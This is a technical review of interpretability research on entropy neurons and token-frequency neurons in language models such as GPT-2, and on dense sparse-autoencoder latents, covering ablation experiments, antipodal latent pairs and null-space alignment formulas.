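In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) came across neurons of this general kind while browsing diagrams of information flow in GPT-2. In each of layers 18 to 23, at least one neuron was among the layer's 100 most active (out of 4,096) more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally large output weights, but multiplying those weights by the unembedding gave a distribution over tokens closer to uniform than usual. Katz and Belinkov called them regularization neurons and suggested that the neurons might add a sort of constant bias to the residual stream, but did not test this by intervening on them.

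The name "entropy neuron" comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), in which Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found similar neurons by a different route. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so they expected any neuron with unusually large weights to be useful enough to offset the penalty. Most of the ones they looked at were uninteresting and responded mainly to the token that marks the beginning of a sequence. But neuron 945 in the last layer of a GPT-2 Medium model seemed to do almost nothing, even though it had the 15th largest weights. Its logit effects had the lowest variance of any neuron in the model.

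To find out what the neuron did, Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at a series of values and compared the effects with those of 20 ordinary neurons from the last two layers. Larger values greatly increased the normalization scale and raised the entropy, but the rank of the correct token stayed mostly unchanged. The loss (the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual next token) rose or fell depending on whether the model had been underconfident or overconfident.

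They also found a neuron one layer earlier whose output weights point almost the opposite way, with a cosine similarity of −0.886. Raising its activation lowered both the scale and the entropy. GPT-2 Small has an even more pronounced pair. The formula predicts these opposite effects if the stream usually has a component in the entropy neuron's output direction, because the second neuron then cancels part of it. They were puzzled that raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy. The formula may explain this too, since it would happen wherever the existing component had the opposite sign. They did not check this, and small direct effects on the logits could be responsible instead.

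Fixing an activation by hand shows what a neuron can do, possibly at values it seldom takes. Stolfo and colleagues, later in 2024, studied the neurons' natural activations on ordinary text and worked out the role of the null space. They selected candidates by large output weights and a low value of

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w)=\mathrm{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{w_t\cdot w}{\|w_t\|\,\|w\|}\right),$$

where $w$ is the neuron's output vector and the variance runs over all tokens $t$. The fraction is the cosine similarity between the neuron's output and a token's unembedding row. A low variance means that the neuron pushes all tokens in much the same way or hardly pushes any. Since the formula divides out the length of $w$, a neuron with tiny weights can also score low, which is why they required large weights as well.

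### Total effects, direct effects and the frozen scale

The hypothesis that these neurons act through the scale makes a testable prediction: most of a neuron's effect should disappear if the scale cannot change. Stolfo and colleagues ran each ablation twice. They replaced the neuron's activation with its mean, which changes the final vector from $x$ to $x'$, and measured the change in loss. Then they made the same replacement but divided $x'$ by the scale of the original vector. If $\mathcal L(v;s)$ is the loss when the model divides the final vector $v$ by $s$, the total effect and the direct effect are

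$$\mathrm{TE}=\mathbb E\,\bigl|\mathcal L(x;s(x))-\mathcal L(x';s(x'))\bigr|,\qquad \mathrm{DE}=\mathbb E\,\bigl|\mathcal L(x;s(x))-\mathcal L(x';s(x))\bigr|.$$

The average is over tokens of text. The scale-mediated share is $1-\mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$. If ablating a neuron changes the loss by 0.010 nats on average (TE) and by 0.002 nats with the scale frozen (DE), the share is 0.8.

The absolute values are needed because a neuron that makes the model less confident lowers the loss on some tokens and raises it on others, so a plain average could be close to zero. They also mean that the share is not a true fraction and can be negative. If the direct route raises the loss by 0.05 on every token and the scale lowers it by 0.04, the total effect is 0.01 and the share is −4. Stolfo and colleagues rejected a simpler statistic, the size of the effect through the scale alone, because any neuron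 with large weights would score highly, including one that strongly boosts a single word. Their ratio picks out neurons with little direct effect relative to their total effect.

On 25,600 tokens of web text, freezing the scale did not significantly change the effects of 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small. It substantially changed the effects of six entropy neurons in the same model, and for some of them the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Selecting neurons with low LogitVar makes small direct effects likely, but it does not guarantee that the total effects will be much larger.

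A test on all the neurons of the last layer does not depend on picking six. For each neuron, Stolfo and colleagues computed the part of its output weights that lies in the effective null space,

$$\rho=\frac{\|V_0^\top w\|}{\|w\|},$$

where the columns of $V_0$ are the 12 bottom singular directions. The neurons with the highest $\rho$ also had the highest scale-mediated shares, around 80% in GPT-2 Small, and the six entropy neurons write almost exclusively into the null space. This agreement is good evidence for the mechanism, because $\rho$ comes from the weights alone and the share comes from running the model on text.

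Many interpretability methods would miss this mechanism because they hold the scale at its original value, which makes each component's contribution to the logits simple to compute. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. On average, the estimated effect on the correct token's logit was off by 49% of the typical size of the true effect. The scale therefore matters for attention heads as well as entropy neurons, though few components may depend on it as heavily as entropy neurons do.

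### Models without the division

The formula also gives a stronger prediction, that entropy neurons should stop working altogether if the final normalization divides by a constant. Baroni and colleagues built such models for a different purpose. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm of GPT-2 with a fixed average value, one normalization step at a time, and continued training the model between replacements so that it could adapt. For comparison, they gave other copies of the models the same amount of extra training with LayerNorm intact.

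In the original GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons with their means lowered the entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without the division, the same replacement changed neither, even though the three neurons still had large weights and low LogitVar and the unembedding still had much the same null space. The effect in the copy with extra training and intact LayerNorm was between the two. Extra training alone had therefore weakened the neurons, possibly because the null space had become slightly smaller, and removing the division eliminated the rest of their effect.

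The models without the division were also overconfident. GPT-2 Medium's average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. The disabled neurons explain only part of the change. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three neurons in the GPT-2 Small copy with intact LayerNorm, its entropy matched that of the model without the division, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06 nats. They also report that the entropy neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family, behaved differently from those in the smaller models. Their description of this difference is hard to reconcile with their GPT-2 Medium result.

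Removing every LayerNorm raised the models' loss on filtered web text by only 0.03 to 0.1 nats, so entropy neurons can't be very important to GPT-2's average loss. Any benefit they have must be on particular kinds of token.

### A hedge against confident errors

A flatter distribution costs a little when the model's favourite token is correct and saves a lot when the model is confidently wrong. In the example with logits 4, 2 and 0, shrinking the logits by a factor of 0.8 raises the loss by 0.07 nats if the first token is correct and lowers it by 0.73 nats if the third is correct. The model gives the third token a probability of 1.6%. If it were in fact correct 10% of the time and the first token were correct otherwise, shrinking the logits would pay off on average. The general rule follows from the derivative of the loss with respect to the factor $a$, evaluated at $a=1$:

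$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{da}=\sum_i p_i z_i - z_t.$$

Here $t$ is the correct token. Slightly shrinking the logits lowers the loss when the correct token's logit is below the average logit, weighted by the model's own probabilities. The model is overconfident when this holds on average over many tokens.

Stolfo and colleagues found this pattern for neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small (neuron 2378 of layer 11, the last). They clipped the neuron's activation at its mean, lowering any value above the mean and leaving the rest unchanged. Clipping slightly lowered the loss on tokens that the model had predicted correctly and raised it on tokens where the model had been confident and wrong. In one passage, the model read the token "Mes" and confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy". The neuron was active at that point and reduced the resulting spike in loss. The strongest entropy neuron of Llama 2 7B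 shows the same pattern.

These gains and losses partly cancel, which fits the small average changes that Baroni and colleagues measured. A neuron can have a large total effect without helping overall, because the total effect counts both improvements and deteriorations.

### Repeated text

Models can easily make confident errors on repeated text. Once a model has detected a repetition, it can predict the next token with great confidence, but the repetition may end at any point. Attention heads called induction heads contribute much of this prediction by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and promoting the token that followed it.

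Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 200-token sequences, each made of a 100-token passage repeated once. The model's loss and entropy dropped sharply in the second copy. The average activations of four of the six entropy neurons also changed substantially there, and no other group of last-layer neurons changed more. The researchers then clipped each neuron during the second copy to its average activation in the first. Clipping neuron 11.2378 reduced entropy by up to 70%, depending on the position, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. The absolute reduction may be smaller than that figure suggests, because entropy in the second copy was already low. Clipping two other neurons, 11.584 and 11.2123, raised entropy slightly, so their activity had been making the model more confident. Entropy neurons in the same layer can therefore have opposite effects on the same text.

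Stolfo and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause the change in neuron 11.2378 by disabling the three strongest induction heads. They forced each head to attend only to the first token of the sequence, as heads often do when they are inactive. Disabling the strongest head alone clearly reduced the neuron's activation. Disabling either of the others alone made little difference, but disabling them along with the strongest brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. For comparison, they disabled heads in the same layers that also attend mostly to the first token but do not respond to repetition. They regard the results as preliminary evidence that induction heads produce an internal signal of repetition and that entropy neurons respond to it. The clipping results also held in 1,000 natural passages that contained a repeated sequence of six tokens, so they are not limited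 to artificial duplicates.

### Token-frequency neurons

Entropy can also change through the numerator of the logit formula. When the context gives little information about the next token, a sensible fallback is to predict each token in proportion to its overall frequency. Stolfo and colleagues found that the higher the entropy of Pythia 410M's prediction, the closer that prediction tends to be to the token frequencies in its training data. They then looked for neurons that move the prediction towards or away from those frequencies, and called them token-frequency neurons.

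The test resembles the one with the frozen scale. They took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the mean, which gives a vector $v$ with one entry per token. After ablating a neuron, which changes the logits from $z$ to $z'$, they restored the original amount of $v$ in the logits:

$$\tilde z=z'+\frac{(z-z')\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v.$$

If the neuron's effect on the loss mostly disappears after this correction, the neuron acts mainly along the frequency direction. Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small both have neurons for which the share of the effect that disappears is about 0.6. For some neurons this share is clearly negative, which shows that routes with opposite effects occur in practice and that such ratios need careful interpretation.

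The two kinds of neuron can raise entropy by the same amount but change the prediction differently. Suppose that in the running example the second token is much more common than the first. A neuron that raises the second token's logit by 1.5 and lowers the first token's by 1 turns logits of 4, 2 and 0 into 3, 3.5 and 0. The entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.74 nats, and the second token becomes the most likely. An entropy neuron acting only through the scale would keep the first token most likely. Freezing the scale also distinguishes the two kinds of neuron, because changes made directly to the logits remain.

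Neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M raises entropy and brings the prediction closer to the token frequencies, even though it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies, so moving closer to the frequencies means predicting them less often.

### Conflicts between the context and stored knowledge

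The link to induction heads suggests that entropy neurons may restrain copying from the context. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Copying Modulation*, using prompts that contradict what a model has learned. A prompt might claim that Paris is the capital of Italy, then repeat the sentence up to the country's name. The model can copy "Italy", answer "France" from stored knowledge, or produce something else.

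They chose neurons with low LogitVar and high $\rho$ in the last layers of several models, including 12 neurons in Microsoft's Phi-1.5. They didn't require large weights, because the neurons in Llama-3-8B that meet the other two criteria have relatively small ones. They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average, counted how often the kind of answer changed, and did the same for 100 equally large random sets of neurons. In Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, ablating the entropy neurons changed the kind of answer more often than ablating about 99% of the random sets did. The evidence is weaker for Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, at 91% and 92.5%.

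Ablating entropy neurons mostly shifted answers towards copying from the context, but the shifts were small. In Phi-1.5, 2.5% of the answers that had come from neither the context nor stored knowledge became copies, compared with 0.3% after random ablations. Among answers from stored knowledge, only 0.4% became copies, compared with 0.2% after random ablations. The clearest effect in Phi-1.5 is thus on answers that came from neither source, although Tighidet and colleagues describe entropy neurons as regulating the balance between the two.

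These changes also probably don't come from the normalization scale. Tighidet and colleagues always let the model output its most probable token, and rescaling all the logits cannot change which token that is. In a LayerNorm model, the bias term makes an exception possible when the top tokens are nearly tied. Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm, which has no bias term, so ablating its last-layer neurons must have changed answers through their direct effects on the logits. A low LogitVar does not rule out such effects. The results are therefore evidence that these neurons influence copying, but they don't show that the neurons do so by regulating entropy.

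*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested whether entropy neurons explain why models differ in confidence from their base versions after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In each model, the study took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and selected the ten with the lowest LogitVar as entropy neurons. The base and post-trained versions shared most of these neurons, with very similar weight statistics, so the study concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence.

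The comparison of weights isn't enough to support that conclusion. In Baroni and colleagues' models without the division, the same neurons kept their large weights and low LogitVar even though they no longer had any effect on the output. Post-training could likewise change the neurons' effect without changing their output weights, by changing when they activate or how large a component earlier layers have already written to the null space. Ablating the neurons in the model before and after post-training, with and without a frozen scale, would show whether their effect on confidence has changed.

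## Dense latents and whether they are artifacts of training

Dense latents are learned by the SAE, whereas entropy neurons are part of the model itself, so dense latents might be artifacts of SAE training. It makes sense to ask whether they describe the model at all before asking whether any of them regulate entropy.

### Why dense latents are a problem

SAEs are useful for interpretation because their latents are sparse. If a latent is active on one token in a thousand, a researcher can read the passages where it is active and often see what they have in common. This is harder for a latent that is active on a third of all tokens, because those passages share little that distinguishes them from the rest of the text. Sun and colleagues say that dense latents are active on 10 to 50% of tokens and are hard to interpret from their activations alone.

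Dense latents are few, but they make up much of an SAE's activity. In the layer 25 SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues count 21 dense latents of one kind and report that these are 20% of all dense latents. That implies about 105 dense latents out of 16,384, or 0.6%. The average number of active latents per token is the sum of all the latents' densities, so on average more than ten of the latents active on a token are dense.

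Dense latents can also mislead methods that build on SAEs. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers find pairs of latents in which a general "parent" covers a more specific "child". The usual test is the share of the child's active tokens on which the parent is also active. One dense latent, active on 20% of the test tokens, had a perfect score as the parent of most of the interpretable child latents. It had no recognisable meaning, so it could hardly be a more general version of those latents.

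### By-product or signal

One view is that dense latents are a by-product of how SAEs learn. With $p_i$ for the density of latent $i$, the training objective of a JumpReLU SAE, averaged over text, is

$$\mathbb E\,\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i p_i,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on active latents. One latent with a density of 0.5 costs as much as fifty with a density of 0.01. The size of an activation makes no difference to the cost. If the residual stream varies a great deal along some direction, a latent for that direction may therefore reduce the error enough to be worth its cost on half of all tokens.

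The L1 penalty, common in older SAEs, adds up the sizes of the activations, so it penalizes latents with large activations more. In the discussion below *JumpReLU SAEs + Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, a reader asked whether the move away from L1 had caused the high-frequency latents. The developers guessed that returning to L1 would get rid of them, but had not checked. Gated SAEs, an earlier design with an L1 penalty, tend to have fewer dense latents than JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, which is consistent with the guess.

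Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs can learn dense latents when $k$, the number of latents kept per token, is large. The SAE could learn the $k$ directions with the most variance and use all of them on every token, which becomes competitive with a sparse solution as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions in the residual stream. In their SAEs for GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, many dense latents appeared from about $k=256$ and especially at $k=512$. The latents at $k=512$ were also noticeably less interpretable, though Gao and colleagues call this observation anecdotal. The model was the same throughout, so the number of dense latents depends on the SAE as well as the model. This dependence alone doesn't make them artifacts, since an SAE with a larger $k$ may capture real signals that one with a smaller $k$ leaves out.

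If dense latents are a by-product of training, a change to training might remove them. Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith (2025) tried this in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* by changing the sparsity penalty. The work appeared in research notes from Google DeepMind, where Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues were investigating whether SAEs help with practical tasks such as detecting harmful intent in prompts.

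A penalty can discourage dense latents only if it depends on how activity is spread over the latents as well as on the total. A simple example is the sum of the squared densities. Suppose an SAE replaces one latent of density 0.3 with three latents that have the same decoder vector and are each active on a different third of its tokens. The sum of the densities stays at 0.3, but the sum of their squares falls from 0.09 to 0.03. The split therefore lowers the squared penalty, even though the three latents together describe exactly what the original did.

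A reader of the Google DeepMind note raised much the same objection, that high-frequency latents might be basis directions of a subspace the model uses all the time. If so, we would expect them to be active often and to look uninterpretable at first. Splitting them could then improve the dictionary's interpretability scores while moving it further from the model's own features. The reader also asked why the spread of the densities should matter.

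The opposing view is that dense latents represent signals that are always present. Chen and Batson wrote about interpretable dense features in 2025, and the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, carried a short update on the subject that year. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, 2025) argued that dense latents capture fundamental signals in the model, and Sun and colleagues made the fullest case. There are good reasons to expect such signals. For example, a model always has to track how far it is into a sentence, because that affects how likely a full stop is.

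### Antipodal pairs

Dense latents have a distinctive geometry, which follows from the rule that a latent's activation cannot be negative. Suppose the residual stream has a coordinate $c$ along a direction $v$, positive on some tokens and negative on others. A latent with decoder vector $v$ can add only positive multiples of $v$ to the reconstruction. To cover the whole line, the SAE needs a second latent with decoder vector $-v$:

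$$c\,v\approx f_+\,v+f_-\,(-v),\qquad f_+\ge 0,\quad f_-\ge 0.$$

If $c$ is 3, the first latent has an activation of about 3 and the second is zero. If $c$ is −3, the first is zero and the second is about 3. Two such latents form an antipodal pair. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that most high-frequency latents belong to such a pair and that the two latents in a pair are never active on the same token.

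An SAE could in principle represent the line with one latent by putting a large negative multiple of $v$ into the decoder bias and having the latent add back a varying positive amount. But this latent would have to be active on almost every token. Two latents can both be zero whenever $c$ is small, so the pair incurs a smaller penalty on the number of active latents.

To measure how closely latent $i$ matches this description, Sun and colleagues compare its encoder and decoder vectors with those of every other latent $j$ and take the highest product of the two cosine similarities:

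$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\Bigl[\cos\bigl(w_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(i)},w_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(j)}\bigr)\cdot\cos\bigl(w_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(i)},w_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(j)}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The antipodality score of two latents is the cosine similarity of their encoder vectors multiplied by that of their decoder vectors. If these similarities are −0.95 and −0.97, the score is 0.92. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, because both similarities would be close to 1, but Sun and colleagues checked for this and found that the score approaches 1 only where both similarities are close to −1. A score above 0.9 therefore requires each similarity to be below −0.9, which puts both pairs of vectors within 26 degrees of exactly opposite. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so chance cannot produce such scores.

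The score rises strongly with density. Most dense latents score above 0.9, particularly those with a density above 0.3. Sun and colleagues found the same trend in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 16 and in TopK SAEs they trained on GPT-2 and on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, so the pairs do not depend on one model or activation function.

If nearly all of the roughly 105 dense latents at layer 25 belong to pairs, they describe only about fifty lines. Each line is also used more often than either of its latents. For example, if both latents in a pair have a density of 0.35 and never fire on the same token, the SAE uses their line on 70% of tokens.

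The split into two latents does look like a consequence of SAE design. *AbsTopK* (2025) argues that SAEs in general have this problem. Their activations cannot be negative, so a single latent cannot represent a concept with two opposite ends, such as male and female, and the SAE divides the axis between separate latents. The paper proposes keeping the activations with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign, and reports better reconstruction and interpretability in tests on several language models.

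According to a third-party summary of work by Sun and colleagues, allowing negative activations eliminates antipodal pairs. This is the result expected from the argument above, but it needs confirmation because the June 2025 version of their paper does not include the experiment. Even if the result holds, signed activations would not remove density. A signed latent that replaced a pair would be active wherever either of the two had been, so it would be denser than both.

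### Retraining without the dense subspace

Latent activations can't be negative, which explains why there are two latents per line but not why the SAE needs the line on so many tokens. To test whether the cause lies in the residual stream, Sun and colleagues removed the dense directions from its activations and trained a new SAE.

They first trained TopK SAEs on the layer 25 residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, using one billion tokens of web text and dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. They then identified the dense latents and the subspace that these span. If the columns of $Q$ are an orthonormal basis of that subspace, removing it turns each activation vector $x$ into

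$$x'=x-QQ^\top x.$$

They trained a new SAE of the same size on these altered vectors. For comparison, they chose an equal number of non-dense latents from the original SAE, removed the subspace spanned by those latents from the original vectors, and trained a third SAE on the result.

At both dictionary sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace learned virtually no dense latents, while the original SAE and the comparison SAE had many more. Sun and colleagues also found that the number of dense latents levelled off within about the first 100,000 training steps in every configuration, so longer training would not remove them.

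This is strong evidence against the simplest by-product theory, which holds that SAE training produces dense latents whatever the data contain. If an SAE needed a certain number of dense latents to work, the new one would have formed them from the remaining directions. As further evidence, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random weights learn different high-frequency latents, but that these latents span much the same subspace. According to the third-party summary, the retraining result also held in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, another claim that the June 2025 version does not contain.

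### Equal numbers, unequal variance

The comparison in the retraining experiment matches the number of latents, but Sun and colleagues do not mention matching the variance. Removing the dense subspace probably removed far more of the variation in the residual stream than removing the other subspace did. A latent active on 30% of tokens has sixty times the mean squared activation of one active on 0.5%, if both are equally strong when active.

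This matters because high variance may be enough to make an SAE learn dense latents. Suppose that a model has a thousand rare features, each with a small component along the same direction $v$. Most tokens activate several of these features, and the sum of their components along $v$ varies from token to token. An SAE that can't use a separate latent for every active feature on every token could reduce its error with one antipodal pair along $v$. The pair would be dense even though none of the model's features are. Removing $v$ would then remove the pair, as in the experiment.

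Sun and colleagues accept that some dense latents may be noisy aggregates of sparse features, and they describe telling these apart from other dense latents as an open challenge. To help with this, researchers could remove non-dense directions that account for as much variance as the dense subspace, train a new SAE on what remains, and count its dense latents. If it still learned many, high variance could not be the whole explanation.

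The number of dimensions removed is less of a concern. If most dense latents come in pairs, they span only about half as many dimensions as the same number of unpaired latents. So the comparison probably removed more dimensions than the main experiment did, and the dense latents still remained.

Some evidence suggests that dense latents do not merely copy the directions of highest variance. Stolfo, Wu and Sachan reported that dense latents align with principal directions of variance, but Sun and colleagues later found that only one antipodal pair closely matches the first principal component. The other dense latents have little of their length in even the top five components. They could still lie in directions with moderately high variance, which this test would miss.

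Even where the subspace holds real signals, individual latents may not correspond to them. A sparsity penalty favours latents aligned with the signals only if the signals are sometimes absent. Suppose two signals lie along perpendicular directions and have values 3 and 0 on some token. Aligned latents can represent this with one active latent, while latents rotated by 45 degrees need two, each contributing 2.1, so the penalty favours the aligned ones. If the values are 3 and 4, both dictionaries need two active latents and reconstruct the vector equally well. When both signals are present on nearly every token, almost nothing favours the aligned latents. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which would explain why the dense subspace is stable between training runs while the individual latents are not.

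### Six kinds of dense latent

If dense latents record real signals, it should be possible to say what some of the signals are. Sun and colleagues examined SAEs from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and describe six classes:

- Position latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole context.
- Context-binding latents stay active over long stretches about one idea, which differs from text to text.
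- Null-space latents have a sizeable part of their encoder vector in the unembedding's effective null space, and a few affect entropy.
- Alphabet latents promote or suppress tokens that begin with the same letter.
- Meaningful-word latents are active mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.
- PCA latents lie close to the first principal component.

The evidence is stronger for some classes than for others. To identify position latents, Sun and colleagues used 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens. They computed the rank correlation between the residual stream's projection on a latent's decoder vector and the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the beginning of the context. They counted a latent as a position latent if the absolute correlation was above 0.4. At that cutoff, position accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ranks, so the latent could mostly represent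 something else. But one paragraph-tracking latent did not respond to artificial line breaks, which suggests that it follows real paragraph structure.

Sun and colleagues also tested context-binding latents by intervening on the model. One pair of latents in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from its search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. For each pair they tested, they had the model continue a text without intervention, then again with the residual stream pushed towards one latent or the other. A second language model compared each continuation with the earlier passages where each latent was active and judged which it resembled. For several pairs in the middle layers, pushing towards a latent reliably moved the continuation towards the idea that latent had tracked in that text.

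When the judge instead compared the continuations with passages from other texts, its verdicts were usually unclear. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, 53 to 80% of these verdicts were unclear, compared with 2 to 5% for passages from the same text. One explanation is that these directions are registers that hold whatever idea is current. Sun and colleagues cannot rule out that each latent has one fixed, very abstract meaning that the judge did not detect. Either way, the intervention shows that the directions influence the text the model generates.

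Alphabet latents do not need to be dense to have the meaning they do. Sun and colleagues found them by multiplying each decoder vector by the unembedding and looking at the 100 tokens whose logits it raises most and the 100 whose logits it lowers most. In the layer 25 SAE, 114 latents had at least one such group in which 90% of the tokens began with the same character. Only 21 of the 114 were dense. The latent for R is active on 16% of tokens, while one for words that begin with "br" is active on 0.6%. Sun and colleagues suggest that SAEs divide these output signals more or less finely depending on how common the letter combinations are. If so, some alphabet latents are dense partly because the SAE divides the signals coarsely, and a finer division might describe the same signals with sparse latents.

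Sun and colleagues state that their classification covers less than half of the dense latents. They chose the cutoffs for illustration, and some latents meet the criteria for two classes. The remaining latents may include both as yet unrecognised signals and aggregates of sparse features. The title's claim that dense latents are features is therefore well supported for some latents and undecided for most.

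### A separate route for dense signals

Real signals may still be a poor match for a sparse dictionary. Deng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, proposed that the residual stream has a dense component with few dimensions and that SAEs learn many of their dense latents in trying to represent it. They gave their SAEs a second route, a linear bottleneck, which can carry $r$ directions without any sparsity constraint. In outline, the reconstruction becomes

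$$\hat x=BAx+W_{\mathrm{dec}}f+b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

where $A$ compresses the vector to $r$ numbers, $B$ expands them again, and $f$ holds the sparse latents. A signal that is present on every token can then pass through the bottleneck, and the latents only need to describe the rest.

Deng and colleagues tested a bottleneck of rank 24, about 1% of the dimensions, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with two kinds of SAE. BatchTopK SAEs choose the largest activations over a whole batch of tokens, and Matryoshka SAEs train smaller dictionaries nested within larger ones. The bottleneck reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. With the number of active latents held equal, the sparse latents in both kinds of SAE also scored better on two tests of how well they isolate particular concepts. The bottleneck removes the component from the dictionary, whereas a frequency penalty makes the SAE describe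 the same component with less frequent latents.

The bottleneck absorbed mainly the top principal components and a few coordinates with unusually large values. High variance therefore seems to produce many of the dense latents at this layer, which fits the variance explanation of the retraining experiment. But the model also depends on the absorbed component, and variance is evidently a poor guide to how much it depends on a direction. Removing the component multiplied next-token loss by 7.5, compared with 2.8 for removing the top 24 principal components, although the two subspaces are nearly identical geometrically.

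Deng and colleagues also compared the bottleneck with the sparse latents. Ablating the 787 latents most closely aligned with the absorbed component multiplied the loss by only 2.9. Ablating 2,048 topic-related latents barely changed the accuracy of classifying exam questions by subject, while removing the absorbed component lowered it from 98.7% to chance. They conclude that sparse dictionaries store this information redundantly and inefficiently.

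A uniform guess over Gemma 2's vocabulary has a loss of about 12.5 nats. After the 7.5-fold rise in loss, the altered model did worse than that if its original loss was above 1.7 nats, as one would expect on ordinary web text. Damage on that scale suggests that the later layers received vectors unlike any they had been trained on. The rise shows that these layers depend on the component, but it is weak evidence of what information the component carries.

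It is unclear how far the result applies to the last layer. Sun and colleagues measured the angles between the subspaces that dense latents (density above 0.2) span at different layers. Layers 10 to 22 share much the same subspace, but the subspaces of the last few layers lie at large angles to it. The number of dense latents is also stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. The component that Deng and colleagues removed at layer 12 therefore probably overlaps little with the dense directions at layer 25. Also, thirteen more layers process the residual stream after layer 12, and each can amplify a disturbance, while only the final normalization and the unembedding follow layer 25.

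Training SAEs with the same kind of bottleneck on layer 25 would be more informative. The effective null space that Sun and colleagues use has ten dimensions, so a bottleneck of rank 24 could represent all of it. If null-space latents exist because so much of the residual stream's variation lies in those ten directions, most of those latents should disappear from the dictionary with the bottleneck in place.

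## Which latents align with the effective null space

To find the latents that belong to the null space, Sun and colleagues measured how much of each latent's encoder vector lies there. For Gemma 2 2B, they define the effective null space as the ten residual-stream directions with the smallest singular values. If $e$ is a latent's encoder vector and the columns of $V_0$ are those ten directions, the latent's alignment score is

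$$\alpha=\frac{\|V_0^\top e\|}{\|e\|}.$$

The score is 0 if the encoder vector is perpendicular to the null space and 1 if it lies entirely inside it. The fraction $\rho$ that Stolfo and colleagues computed for neurons has the same form, with a neuron's output weights in place of $e$.

In the layer 25 SAE, 99.6% of latents score below 0.2. Sun and colleagues call the remaining 0.4% null-space-aligned. Three quarters of the aligned latents are dense, and these make up 40% of all dense latents in the SAE.

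### From shares to counts

The SAE has 16,384 latents, so 0.4% is about 66 aligned latents, of which about 49 are dense. If those 49 are 40% of the dense latents, there are about 123 dense latents. The count of dense alphabet latents gave a lower total of about 105. Rounding explains most of the difference, since a share rounded to 0.4% could mean anything from about 57 to 74 aligned latents. If there were 58, about 43 would be dense, and the total number of dense latents would be just under 110. The published shares are reasonably consistent, and there are probably close to 60 aligned latents, about 45 of them dense.

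On these figures, 40% of dense latents are aligned, compared with about 0.1% of the others (about 15 latents). A dense latent is therefore roughly 400 times as likely to be aligned, although most dense latents are not.

Aligned latents and alphabet latents could together account for up to 60% of the dense latents at layer 25. Across the whole model, the classification covers less than half of the dense latents. The two classes may overlap, however. In their overview of the classes, Sun and colleagues counted any latent that met both criteria as an alphabet latent.

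### A signed sum or a length

The formula for $\alpha$ above follows the paper's description in words, which is a fraction of the encoder vector's norm. The formula that Sun and colleagues print is different. With $v_1,\dots,v_{10}$ for the ten bottom directions, it amounts to

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{printed}}=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{10}v_j^\top e}{\|e\|}.$$

This is a signed sum of ten components, so positive and negative ones can cancel. The sum can also exceed 1, reaching $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.2$ for a unit vector inside the null space with ten equal components. The table compares the two formulas for unit encoder vectors.

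| Components along the ten directions | Signed sum | Share of length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, then nine zeros | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.3, −0.3, then eight zeros | 0 | 0.42 |
| ten components of 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| ten components of −0.05 | −0.5 | 0.16 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the two formulas classify the second and third vectors differently. The signed sum also depends on the sign of each singular direction, which is arbitrary. Reversing a direction $v_j$ along with its vocabulary pattern $a_j$ leaves the unembedding unchanged, so software can return either sign. For the vector in the second row of the table, reversing the second direction would change the signed sum from 0 to 0.6 but leave the share of length at 0.42.

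The choice of formula also affects how many latents would align by chance. In 2,304 dimensions, each component of a random unit vector has a standard deviation of 1/48, so the sum of ten has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}/48\approx 0.066$. A signed sum of 0.2 is three standard deviations above zero, and about 20 of 16,384 random vectors would exceed it, which is up to a third of the number of aligned latents. The share of length is also typically 0.066 for a random vector, but it varies much less. The probability that it exceeds 0.2 is around $10^{-15}$, so we would expect no latents to align by chance.

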